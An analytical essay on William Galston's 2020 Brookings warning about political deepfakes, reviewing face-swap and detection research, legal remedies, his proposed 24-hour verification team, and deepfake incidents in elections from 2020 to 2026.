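# William Galston's "Is Seeing Still Believing?": A 2020 Warning About Deepfakes in Politics and What Followed

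## January 2020: what the essay says deepfakes will do to political truth

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The word comes from the handle of a Reddit user who released a free tool for making such videos in 2017. Few early deepfakes were political. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020) reports in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the security firm Deeptrace found about 15,000 deepfakes on the web in the summer of 2019, and that 96% of them were pornography.

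William Galston, a political theorist who had advised President Bill Clinton on domestic policy, wrote about the political effects of deepfakes for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. His essay, *Is Seeing Still Believing?*, appeared on January 8, 2020, in a series called "AI Governance". Brookings discloses that Microsoft supports the initiative behind the series and that Amazon, Facebook and Google give the institution general funding. It says no donation influenced the findings.

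### How a face swap worked in 2019

Galston thought that fakes nobody could tell from real footage might arrive within the year, in time for the presidential election. His main evidence was a method that three Israeli researchers had published the previous August. Nirkin, Keller and Hassner (2019), in *FSGAN*, described a program for face swapping, which means replacing one person's face in a video with another's while keeping the original movement and speech. Suppose a forger has a video of an actor talking and wants a senator's face on it. For each frame, the program does the following:

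1. It marks 70 points on the actor's face, which together record the pose and the expression.
2. A neural network redraws the senator's face to match those points. If the head has turned a long way from the available picture of the senator, the network gets there in several small turns. If the forger has video of the senator, the program mixes the three views closest in angle.
3. Another network marks which pixels of the actor's frame are face and which are hair, and a further one fills in any part of the senator's face that is missing, for instance because hair covered it in the original picture.
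4. A last network blends the new face into the frame so that skin tone and lighting match.

The researchers trained the drawing networks against other networks that classified faces as real or generated. This setup is called a generative adversarial network, the "GAN" in the name.

Earlier programs could do much of this, but they had to be trained on each new face, so a forger typically needed thousands of pictures of the person and had to wait for the training to finish. Nirkin and colleagues trained their networks on 5,500 videos of many different people, so the networks learned how faces in general turn and change expression. That training took about two days on eight high-end processors and doesn't have to be repeated. One such processor can then use the finished networks to swap any two faces at about ten frames a second. Galston notes that the researchers released their model publicly.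 They argued that publication would speed up work on detection and force lawmakers to act, while secrecy would leave the method to a select few.

However, Galston takes more from the paper than is in it, because a deepfake can be cheap without being undetectable. In tests on 500 videos, FSGAN followed the actor's pose more closely than the free DeepFakes software did (an average error of 2.5 degrees against about 4), but it was no better at preserving identity and barely better on image quality. The researchers trained it at no more than 256 by 256 pixels, and likeness and texture got worse as the head turned further. FSGAN also didn't produce the voice, so a forger needed a good mimic or separate speech software.

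### The argument, claim by claim

Galston begins by arguing that people are getting better at making fakes much faster than at detecting them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, had estimated that researchers working on video synthesis outnumbered those working on detection by 100 to 1. Galston adds that even a reliable detector would work more slowly than the forgers, so a false video could dominate the news for days or weeks, and that technology companies would hesitate to label a video unless the verdict was certain. A small field can still produce a good detector, but Galston's point about delay doesn't depend on Farid's ratio. Another Brookings commentary, *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and the uncertain future of truth*, predicts a shorter delay, with reliable evidence of fabrication usually emerging within days or even hours, though that could still be too late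 just before an election.

Galston also expects people to believe the fakes. He draws on the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who had written an influential survey of the subject. The harms they list are distorted public debate, manipulated elections, loss of trust in institutions, weaker journalism, deeper social divisions, danger to public safety, and hard-to-repair damage to the reputations of prominent people. One of their examples is a Russian-made fake video of a white police officer shouting racial slurs. Galston's most alarming example is a fake of President Trump ordering American forces into action against North Korea, which he thinks could trigger a nuclear war.

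Galston writes as if people will more or less automatically believe a fake that looks real. Sorell (2022) disagrees in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, arguing that technical quality is only part of what makes visual misinformation believable. A fake may also be damaging even if nobody believes it. Rini reproduces a 2018 request for a compromising fake of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. The requester expected it to destroy Kadyrov's reputation even though everyone would know it was fake.

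The opposite danger is that politicians will dismiss real recordings as fake. Galston calls this worse, and describes it as "an evasion that will be hard to disprove". Chesney and Citron had already coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by doing this. Galston cites their work repeatedly and describes the same thing, but he never uses the phrase. He also leaves out their point that the excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns that convincing fakes are possible, so a liar can benefit from other people's deepfakes, or from mere publicity about them. Warnings like Galston's therefore also make the excuse somewhat more plausible.

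Party loyalty explains how people could both believe fakes and disbelieve real recordings, two predictions that would otherwise be in tension. Galston expects voters who cannot determine what happened to stay in their partisan bubbles and trust only the politicians and media figures on their own side. Such a voter can accept a forgery that hurts the other party and dismiss a genuine recording that hurts their own.

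Galston also takes his last claim from Chesney and Citron, who wrote in October 2018 that a well-timed and carefully scripted deepfake "could tip an election" (quoted in Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, *Deepest Fakes*, 2026). This is the easiest of his claims to defend and the least informative, because almost anything can tip a close enough election and Galston gives no probability.

### Replaying the Romney recording

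Galston uses a 2012 recording to show how denial would work. In it, Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, told donors at a private meeting that 47% of Americans were content to have the government supply their basic needs. Nobody disputed that the recording was real. By 2020, Galston writes, a campaign would have technological grounds for disputing it, and conflicting testimony from the people in the room could add to the confusion.

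Romney could have denied the words by claiming that someone had altered one minute of a genuine recording. He could hardly have denied attending the event, since the guests and his campaign schedule would have shown he was there. His staff could have repeated his claim, and the guests, who had paid to support him, had good reason to back him up or keep quiet. Whoever made the recording could have disputed the claim, but that person might have been anonymous and would probably have been hostile to him.

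Other evidence could still have settled whether the recording was genuine. An examiner could have asked for the original file and the device, and checked whether the disputed minute fit naturally with the footage before and after it. Catering staff with no stake in the campaign could have said what they heard. Reporters could have asked the guests separately what Romney had said instead. A second recording from another table would have been the best evidence.

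Second recordings have settled a real dispute. Rini recounts that in 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini fears that this kind of proof will lose its force once anyone can produce a second fake on demand. Her worry is fair when one person supplies both recordings, but weaker when two strangers supply them and both the words and the background noise match. Casting doubt on a recording has also failed before. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, faced an audio recording of himself harassing a reporter. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but soon had to resign.

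Galston's example is therefore strongest for a closed event with a friendly audience and only one recording, because a rally filmed on a thousand phones is much harder to deny.

### The cases from abroad

Galston offers five foreign cases as signs that the problem is already global, but only one clearly involved a deepfake. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a video in which Trump appeared to urge Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Rini reports that the party later said it had wanted to provoke a conversation and had not meant to fool anybody, though some commenters thought the video was real. By Galston's account, the uproar died down only when the party's media team admitted the forgery, and no detector played a part.

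In Gabon, by contrast, people doubted a video that was probably real. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months when the video of him came out in late 2018. Some opponents called it machine-generated, and some thought he was dead. Galston writes that a suspected deepfake may have contributed to an attempted coup. But Bongo later reappeared, and Rini judges it unlikely that the video was a deepfake; it was the accusation that contributed to the failed coup. This is not quite a liar's dividend, since the people who called the video fake were not escaping blame and may well have believed what they said.

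The other three cases are weaker evidence. For Malaysia, Galston mentions a suspected deepfake in an unsuccessful effort to drive out the economic affairs minister, but he cites no finding that the recording was fake, so the case supports neither danger. The quarrel between Saudi Arabia and Qatar may have started, he writes, with a fake news story containing invented quotes from Qatar's emir, which would not have required a deepfake. He describes the 2017 operation against Emmanuel Macron in France as a high-tech Russian disinformation campaign but mentions no forged recording. Both cases belong to the longer history of political lying. The facts about the recording are reasonably clear in only two cases. In one, a government party's rivals wrongly doubted a video, and in the other, a party's audience was partly fooled by a fake. The evidence available in January 2020 therefore supported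 the fear that people would reject real recordings at least as well as the fear that they would believe fake ones.

### From undetectable fakes to no reliable evidence

Galston's central argument is that if it becomes virtually impossible to detect fakes, people will have to decide whom to believe "without reliable evidence". But that premise concerns only what people can learn by examining the recording itself. It doesn't show that witnesses, documents, other recordings or the known habits of whoever supplied the file would stop being reliable evidence.

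Diamantis and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, test this step by assuming the worst case. They imagine "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and match genuine recordings so exactly that no instrument can tell them apart. Courts could still cope, they argue, because they have always dealt with evidence that is easy to falsify, such as testimony and paintings. The safeguard is an adversarial process in which each side probes the other's evidence and jurors learn the context, such as who made the recording and what that person stood to gain.

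They expect the lesson from courtrooms to apply to society at large, which is their least persuasive claim. A trial can take months, a judge can compel witnesses to appear, and jurors have to hear both sides. A voter who sees a clip on the Friday before an election has none of that. Galston's inference fails as he states it, but a narrower version holds, which is that reliable evidence may exist but arrive too late or come from people half the electorate does not trust. He has to accept something like this himself, because he ends by proposing a team of experts to judge suspected fakes within 24 hours, which would be pointless if reliable evidence did not exist.

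### Are recordings a special kind of evidence?

Rini, a philosopher, argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop", a check that keeps ordinary testimony honest. Sometimes they correct a false statement, as when a tape from June 1972 showed that President Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate investigation. More often, they make people speak more carefully about public events that somebody may have filmed. In her view, looking at a photograph or video is close to seeing the event, whereas someone looking at a painting has to trust the painter. After enough public disputes over possible deepfakes, recordings would be like paintings, only as trustworthy as the people who made them. They would then be another form of testimony and could no longer serve as a check on it.

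Rini argues that deepfakes are more dangerous than Photoshop, which people have lived with for decades. Video is more gripping than a still picture, she says, and machine learning lets forgers flood the public with fakes and respond to each challenge with a new one. Perhaps her best argument is that people who doubt a photograph usually ask for the video, and have nothing further to ask for if they doubt that too.

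In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, raises a similar worry in terms of probability. He argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. People trust video partly because faking it has been slow and costly, according to an early account of his view, Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe, a 50% chance that a video of it would appear if he did, and a 0.5% chance that a fake would appear if he did not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the video raises the chance of guilt to 92%. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to 5%, seeing the video raises the chance of guilt only to 53%, even if the video is genuine.

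The size of the effect depends on how common fakes become. If they went from 1 in 200 to 1 in 190, the 92% figure would hardly change. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) agrees with Fallis about the direction of the effect but questions his alarm, using models of animal signalling to argue that deepfakes may produce more false positives and still pose a negligible threat.

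Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes Rini's starting point. He argues that viewers have always relied on a social practice as well as the camera. Newsrooms punished people who doctored pictures, and viewers relied on that, much as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who made and maintained it. Where the norms were weak, fakery was common. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold composite pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by pasting the heads of real Communards onto actors. A photography editor wrote in 1898 that everybody faked. American newspaper photographers later made "faker" an insult and used it to build a reputation for accuracy. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse. Anyone who thinks they make recordings worthless would have to think the same of photographs from most of the medium's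 history.

Habgood-Coote also argues that convincing deepfakes are hard to make, pointing to the clumsy 2022 fake of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky, and writes that they require large sets of images of the target. That part has not held up, and FSGAN had already removed the need for such sets in 2019, but his argument about norms does not depend on it. Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia at the US National Security Council, accepts from the start of *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) that deepfakes have become easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings. He looks for better safeguards in institutions instead of digital tools. In a podcast discussion, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he puts this in the context of centuries of fakery.

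The historical argument shows convincingly that deepfakes have precedents, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Rini points out that recordings have sometimes mattered most to people whom institutions did not believe, such as Black Americans who filmed police brutality on their phones. Telling them to rely on trusted institutions gives up much of what they gained by filming. This answer also requires institutions that people on both sides trust, and Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that these are eroding; a certificate of authenticity is useless to a citizen who distrusts the certifier. Galston had seen the same difficulty in an American press already split along party lines.

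## 2019 to 2022: the remedies the essay weighed and their first test

### Looking for signs of forgery

A reliable machine test for fakes would ease the problem of trust, because people on both sides could in principle run the same test and get the same answer. Most of the technical projects Galston reviews in his Brookings essay were attempts to build one. Two came from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

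DARPA's Media Forensics program, or MediFor, began in 2016 with the goal of building an automatic system that would detect manipulation in an image or video and show how it was done. According to GovernmentCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*, program manager Matt Turek described checks at three levels. The software first tests whether the pixels are consistent with one another. It then tests whether the scene obeys the laws of physics, such as whether a moving boat leaves the right wake. Finally, it compares the picture with outside information. Turek's example was a neural network that estimates temperature and humidity from the pixels, so that an examiner can compare the estimates with that day's weather records. The system combines the results into a single integrity score. Passing all these checks is harder than passing any one of them, but a face swap of a senator at an indoor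 lectern would not affect the scene's physics or any evidence of the weather, so the software would have to detect it from the pixels.

DARPA created Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, to counter forgers who could fool statistical tests. Its researchers were to look for errors of meaning, such as a generated face with mismatched earrings. DARPA's *SemaFor* describes the hope that forgers would have to get every detail right, while defenders would need to find only one or a few mistakes. Turek (2019), in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, showed prospective contractors an invented news story. Its text describes a violent crowd protesting in the rain outside the Capitol, but in the accompanying video a speaker welcomes everyone to a beautiful spring day and people cheer. Software that could compare the two would detect the conflict. But people sometimes wear mismatched earrings, and reporters sometimes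 get the weather wrong, so a single error can't prove a forgery. SemaFor also came too late for the 2020 election. Edwards (2021) reported DARPA's choice of research teams in March 2021, four months after the vote.

### Learning how a politician moves

Google and DARPA also funded a method for protecting particular politicians. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, relied on the fact that people move their faces and heads in characteristic ways as they speak. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A face swap carries the actor's expressions instead of the politician's. In a lip-sync fake, where the forger changes only the mouth, the mouth no longer moves with the rest of the face. The researchers' "soft biometric" test works like this:

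1. Software tracks the face through a ten-second clip and measures 20 features, such as the lift of the eyebrows, the tilt of the head and the width of the mouth.
2. For each of the 190 possible pairs of features, it calculates how closely the two rise and fall together.
3. A classifier that has learned from hours of genuine video of the politician judges whether the 190 numbers fit that person.

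The classifier needs no examples of fakes, which is useful because forgers keep changing their methods.

Galston reports that this technique had reached 92% accuracy in experiments. His figure probably comes from results like those in a draft of the researchers' paper, *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), which gave average scores from 0.92 for Donald Trump to 0.98 for Elizabeth Warren. These scores measure how often the classifier would rank a random genuine clip above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. They are not the share of clips it classified correctly, and a classifier with a high score can still make many errors. When the researchers set the classifier strictly enough that only 1% of face-swapped Trump clips passed as real, it accepted just 31% of the genuine Trump clips. Longer videos gave better results, at least for Obama, but his score fell to 0.61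 on interviews in which he paused more and often looked away from the camera. It recovered only to 0.82 after the researchers added such interviews to the training. A secret recording of a private event, like the one of Romney, would probably also be hard to classify.

A later version of the method did better. In March 2022, during the Russian invasion of Ukraine, a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering appeared online. In *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, Boháček and Farid (2022) rebuilt the method for him and added arm movements and voice. Using facial movements alone, the classifier caught fewer than a fifth of the clips from lip-sync fakes that the researchers had commissioned. Using all three kinds of evidence, it caught every fake clip and accepted more than 99% of the genuine ones. The second figure is probably too high,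 because the researchers randomly assigned heavily overlapping clips to training and testing, so the classifier had been trained on near-copies of much of the genuine test footage. They also had only three minutes of actual deepfakes. And they needed at least eight hours of authentic video, which exists for a president but not for most candidates for a state legislature.

### Facebook's contest

In September 2019 Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build a detector that would work on anybody. It budgeted $10 million, including $1 million in prizes, and paid more than 3,400 actors to appear in the videos. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, explain that the organisers made over 100,000 fakes with several methods, including FSGAN, the program that had alarmed Galston. Entrants trained their detectors on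 these clips and could check their progress on a public test set. The organisers then ran the detectors on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen, half of them fake. Half of the clips in this final test set came from the internet.

The best score on the public set was 82.56%. On the unseen clips, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the winner scored 65.18%, and none of the 2,114 participants reached 70%. The winning detector had ranked fourth on the public set, and the runner-up 37th. About 40% of the final submissions scored worse under the contest's rule than a program that gave every video an even chance of being fake. Entrants had evidently trained their detectors to recognise traits of particular forgery programs rather than anything common to all fakes. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, an earlier paper by Boháček and Farid (2022),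 includes a test of the winning detector on the surrender video, where it scored 1.7%. One video can't establish a general failure rate, but this was a crude fake that people had quickly recognised.

Even a much better detector could not screen everything people upload. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million videos. A detector that met DARPA's final target for SemaFor would catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine items. In a million videos with one fake among them, it would probably catch the fake but would also flag about 50,000 real videos. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2020) that an imperfect detector could still deter less skilled forgers and reduce the work of human reviewers.

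Forgers can also use detectors to improve their fakes, as Alex Engler pointed out in another Brookings Institution report, which Galston cites only in a footnote. A deepfake detector does the same job as the classifying half of a generative adversarial network, so a forger who obtains one can train new fakes against it until they pass. Forgers can learn from published research too. Fakes with normal blinking appeared only a few months after researchers in Albany announced that deepfaked people blinked oddly. Engler concluded that researchers should stop releasing their detectors to everyone. Boháček and Farid later kept theirs from the public but offered it to reputable news organisations and government agencies. Engler's argument is sound for any detector a forger can obtain, though fooling one detector doesn't guarantee fooling another. But secrecy creates a political problem, because voters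 who can't inspect a detector have to trust whoever runs it.

### The legal options

Galston takes most of his legal analysis from Chesney and Citron, and he is pessimistic about nearly all the legal remedies. He thinks an outright ban on deepfakes would probably be unconstitutional. Existing copyright and defamation laws would be of limited use. One practical reason, according to Engler, is that these laws mostly require the victim to find the person who made the fake, who may be anonymous or live abroad.

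Galston sees more promise in narrowing Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Chesney and Citron argue that courts have stretched this protection to cover even companies that knowingly distribute illegal material. They would keep it only for companies that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services, and they cite a recent law that holds platforms responsible for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. In elections, though, the change would matter only where the post itself is unlawful. Galston concedes that criminal law does more to protect victims of stalking or incitement than to protect the political process, and that the federal agencies for trade, communications and elections can't do much either. A candidate could sue a platform over a defamatory deepfake, but if a fake misled voters without defaming anyone,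 nobody might have a claim.

California had already tried a direct rule, AB 730, which applied in the 60 days before an election. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021), the law prohibited distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate with "actual malice", or with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It exempted media outlets and websites that clearly disclosed that the recording was inaccurate or of doubtful authenticity. The law was due to lapse on January 1, 2023. Galston says only that its survival in court "remains to be seen", and courts did not rule on California's later election laws until after 2022.

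Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in Congress in June 2019. The bill would have made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake without a digital marker and a written statement disclosing the alteration, and it would have let victims sue for damage to their reputations. Galston thought it had little chance of passing. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that its broad wording would cover satire and entertainment as well as malicious fakes. Another objection was that honest people would be the most likely to add the labels, while those trying to swing an election would leave them off. This objection is more damaging because better drafting could protect satire but could not make a foreign intelligence service label its work.

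President Trump signed the first federal law on deepfakes on December 20, 2019, less than three weeks before Galston's essay appeared, but the essay doesn't mention it. According to Meneses, the law ordered a report on foreign use of deepfakes, required the government to tell Congress about foreign deepfakes aimed at US elections, and created a prize for detection research. It did not restrict what anyone could make or post.

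### The 24-hour team

Since none of this seemed likely to work in time for November 2020, Galston proposed a stopgap, which he called an "anti-deepfake SWAT team". It would have worked as follows:

1. The best researchers from universities and companies form a nonpartisan team, with a hotline open day and night.
2. A candidate for elected office who suspects a deepfake sends the recording to the team.
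3. The team analyses it and gives a judgment within 24 hours.
4. The team passes its judgment to a named contact at each of as many news outlets and social media companies as possible, across the political spectrum.
5. Outlets that have signed a voluntary pledge label every recording the team judges to be a deepfake as false and misleading. Internet platforms also remove it.

Galston says the plan depends on both major parties and their candidates taking part. If it worked in 2020, the team could become permanent. The parties have a reasonable case for joining early, because before a fake appears neither knows which of them it will hurt. After that, the party that benefits has much less reason to cooperate.

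The plan looks weaker against Galston's own account of the problem. A verdict in 24 hours would be much better than the days or weeks he feared, but it might still come too late. In May 2019, videos of a speech by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed and distorted so that she seemed drunk or ill, circulated on Facebook. Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) recount in *About That Pelosi Video* that the Washington Post had already exposed the editing when Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani tweeted a link to one of them. Trump tweeted a different clip that evening, cut to make Pelosi appear to stammer. The slowed video still drew millions of views on Facebook. A correct verdict was available within hours, but it did not stop powerful people from sharing the video or others from watching it.

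The pledge would partly overcome technology companies' reluctance to act on uncertain verdicts, because it moves the decision to the team. But Galston doesn't say how sure the team must be, or what outlets should do if it can't tell. The team would at least avoid the problem of fakes being rare, because candidates would send it only suspicious recordings. If half of these were fake, a detector that met DARPA's final target would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged a recording as fake. The winner of Facebook's contest would be right only about 65% of the time, if it erred equally often on real and fake clips. Human judgment would help somewhat. Boháček and Farid describe experiments by Groh and colleagues in which untrained viewers spotted 66% of deepfakes, and pooling their answers raised accuracy to 80%. Experts who could also contact witnesses and ask for the original file might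 do better still, though probably not in every case within a day.

The plan does least about the danger that Galston calls worse, that politicians will dismiss real recordings as fake. Only candidates may submit recordings, so a reporter with a genuine tape can't have it verified. A candidate who is lying can avoid the team, or submit the tape and spend the next day saying that experts are looking into it. If the experts find no sign of manipulation, the candidate can reply that the forgery was too good for them to detect. The pledge requires outlets to label fakes but not to do anything when a recording turns out to be real. Galston could have fixed some of this by letting journalists submit recordings and having the team publish its finding and evidence when it judged a recording authentic.

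Another gap in the pledge is that it covers only recordings the team judges to be deepfakes. The Pelosi video was a cheapfake, a misleading recording made with ordinary editing rather than AI. The team Galston proposes would therefore have had no mandate to label it, though he ends his essay by criticising Facebook for refusing to take it down and warning Mark Zuckerberg not to bet his company on "business as usual".

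### Campaigns defending themselves

Chesney and colleagues had offered different advice eight months earlier. They wanted each campaign to prepare for "attack fakes", including cheapfakes, much as it prepares for hostile advertisements. A campaign should denounce the practice in advance, set aside staff and money for exposing fakes, and have a direct line to the main platforms. They argued that nobody was better placed to document where a candidate was and what the candidate said. The platforms could then decide what to do, though Chesney and colleagues wanted removal reserved for the most obvious cases. For most others, they preferred making the video harder to find and adding a warning that viewers had to acknowledge before watching.

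A campaign can act against deepfakes without the other party's agreement, and it can answer one in minutes if its records are good. Zelensky's experience in 2022 supports this advice. He had warned that Russia would produce a fake video of him surrendering, and Boháček and Farid say the video was exposed quickly because of that warning and its crude quality. The video had nevertheless spread on social media and appeared briefly on Ukrainian television.

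But a campaign is never neutral. Its denial may satisfy supporters, but opponents have good reason to discount it, and the staff who expose a forgery can later call a genuine recording fake. Chesney and colleagues saw part of this risk, noting that Trump had already suggested in private that someone had faked the Access Hollywood tape, a genuine recording of him. The two plans would work better together, with the campaign supplying schedules and its own recordings and an independent team deciding what they prove.

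### November 2020

Facebook changed its rules in January 2020, the month Galston's essay appeared. Meneses reports that it said it would remove edited or synthetic material if an average person would not notice the change and would probably believe that someone "said words that they did not actually say". This rule would cover most of the deepfakes Galston feared, but not clearly the Pelosi video, because she had said the words and the editor had only changed how she sounded. In 2019, YouTube had taken that video down, while Facebook had made it less prominent and added a note that fact-checkers found it misleading. Twitter followed in February 2020 with a broader rule on "synthetic or manipulated media" likely to cause harm.

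The deepfakes Galston warned about largely failed to appear in the 2020 election. A month before the vote, NPR's *Where are the deepfakes in this presidential election?* (2020) found few examples. The exception it named was a clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which Trump had tweeted. An advocacy group called RepresentUs also made advertisements with deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un telling Americans that they were ruining their own democracy, but these were not meant to deceive. The security firm Nisos had correctly forecast a year earlier that deepfakes would not feature widely in disinformation campaigns around the election. Galston had given no probability, so the result doesn't refute him.

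Older tricks were enough to mislead people. Hany Farid, who had worked on the soft biometric models, told NPR that a deepfake was a bazooka and ordinary video editing a slingshot, "and it turns out the slingshot works". One popular video seemed to show Biden wearing a hidden wire at a debate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) explains that the wire was a crease in his shirt, so the deception required no forgery. A deepfake took data, time and skill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the need to avoid attribution would also hold sophisticated groups back.

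Meneses argues that the warnings helped keep malicious deepfakes out of the election by leading platforms to intervene, states to pass laws and the public to become more alert. He also credits the difficulty of the technology. One election can't show how much each cause mattered, but some are more plausible than others. Only California and Texas had passed laws, and neither state could do much about a forger abroad. If public alertness had been decisive, cheapfakes should have done badly too, and they did not. Difficulty and cost explain why forgers avoided deepfakes and kept using simpler methods. Platform rules may have strengthened that preference, since filters were more likely to catch an AI-made video than an ordinary edit.

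The election was therefore a poor test of most of the remedies, because there were so few deepfakes to use them on. It was also a limited test of the opposite danger, that people would dismiss real videos as fake. CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* (May 2020) reported that experts worried less about a fake of a candidate than about how people would react to knowing such fakes were possible. The absence of deepfakes doesn't show that this worry was wrong. By 2022 people were claiming, without any basis, that President Biden's video addresses were deepfakes meant to hide his death or incapacity.

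The experts NPR interviewed did not expect the lull to last. David Doermann of the University at Buffalo thought local races were at greater risk, since others would quickly expose a fake of a national candidate. Turek said nobody could yet download an app, give it a script and get a convincing video of a chosen person, but he thought that might become possible within a few years.

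## 2023 to 2026: what AI-made fakes did in elections and to public trust

Within a few years of the 2020 election, companies were selling the tools that Matt Turek of DARPA had said did not yet exist. From early 2023, anyone could use a cheap online service to clone a voice from a short recording, which FSGAN, the face-swapping program in Galston's essay, could not do. In February 2024, OpenAI showed a model that produced video from a written description, and by 2025 public tools from OpenAI and Google could generate video and speech together. These are examples of generative AI, models that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. PolitiFact pointed out that the 2024 presidential election was the first in which the public had wide access to such tools.

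### Slovakia, Ireland and Texas

The case that best fits Galston's fear of a well-timed forgery comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovakia's campaign silence, which covers the 48 hours before a vote, made a rebuttal harder to spread. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won about 23% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia about 18%.

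The result can't show that a deepfake decided this election, although people often cite it as an example. Nobody knows how many voters heard the recording or changed their minds because of it. Most earlier polls had put Smer ahead. Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia first, but exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and those people had already had their chance to hear the recording. The gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore a polling error, not evidence of a late swing. For the recording to have changed which party came first, it would have had to make about one voter in 40 switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about twice as many Progressive Slovakia voters at home. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence of it.

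Ireland had a similar scare in its 2025 presidential race. In the last days before the vote on October 24, a video made to look like a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, appeared to show the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Connolly denounced the video and complained to the electoral commission, and Meta removed it from Facebook. She won with 63% of first-preference votes, more than twice the share of her main rival, Heather Humphreys. The video may have kept some of her supporters at home, but not enough to change the result. The lie was unusually easy to rebut, because a candidate only has to say that she is still running. Šimečka had to deny a private conversation, which is much closer to the position Galston imagined for Mitt Romney.

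In Texas, AI-made fakes targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, for months. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reported in June that a conservative nonprofit was running AI-made ads that skewed his words and positions. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later released an ad in which an AI-made Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a fabricated monologue on God and gender, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. However, the ad was based on things Talarico had really said, but combined them, changed some of the wording and sometimes dropped the context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

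Talarico had time and money to answer. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one of his ads, in which he walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the attacks and denies them one by one. Another of his ads carried the note "Made by humans, not AI." But of the $96 million that advertisers of all kinds spent on the race in the two weeks to October 11, only 27% favoured him, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

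Talarico won, so the fakes didn't lose him the seat. They may still have reduced his margin, or the backlash may have increased it. Of these contests, Slovakia's is the only one in which the target of the forgery lost, so only it could be an example of what Galston feared.

### The reviews of 2024

Individual cases can mislead because the most famous ones are the alarming ones. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan therefore examined every case in WIRED magazine's list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor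 or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

One of these was the best-known American fake of the year, a robocall before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote. Michigan Public (2024) reports that a Democratic consultant commissioned it and said he did so to raise the alarm about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in misinformation about the US election.

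The 78 cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so a forgery that fooled everyone would be missing. The cost comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because a few hundred dollars is little to a campaign but a lot to a bored teenager, and hiring an actor takes time and creates a witness. Simon and Altay (2025) concede something like this in a footnote to *Don't Panic (Yet)*, where they write that propagandists have less reason to settle for crude edits once a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make. The finding about intent is firmer, and it matches what NPR's reporters saw. Michigan Public reports that the expected wave of deceptive deepfakes did not arrive in 2024, and that the most visible AI content was memes that nobody tried to pass off as real.

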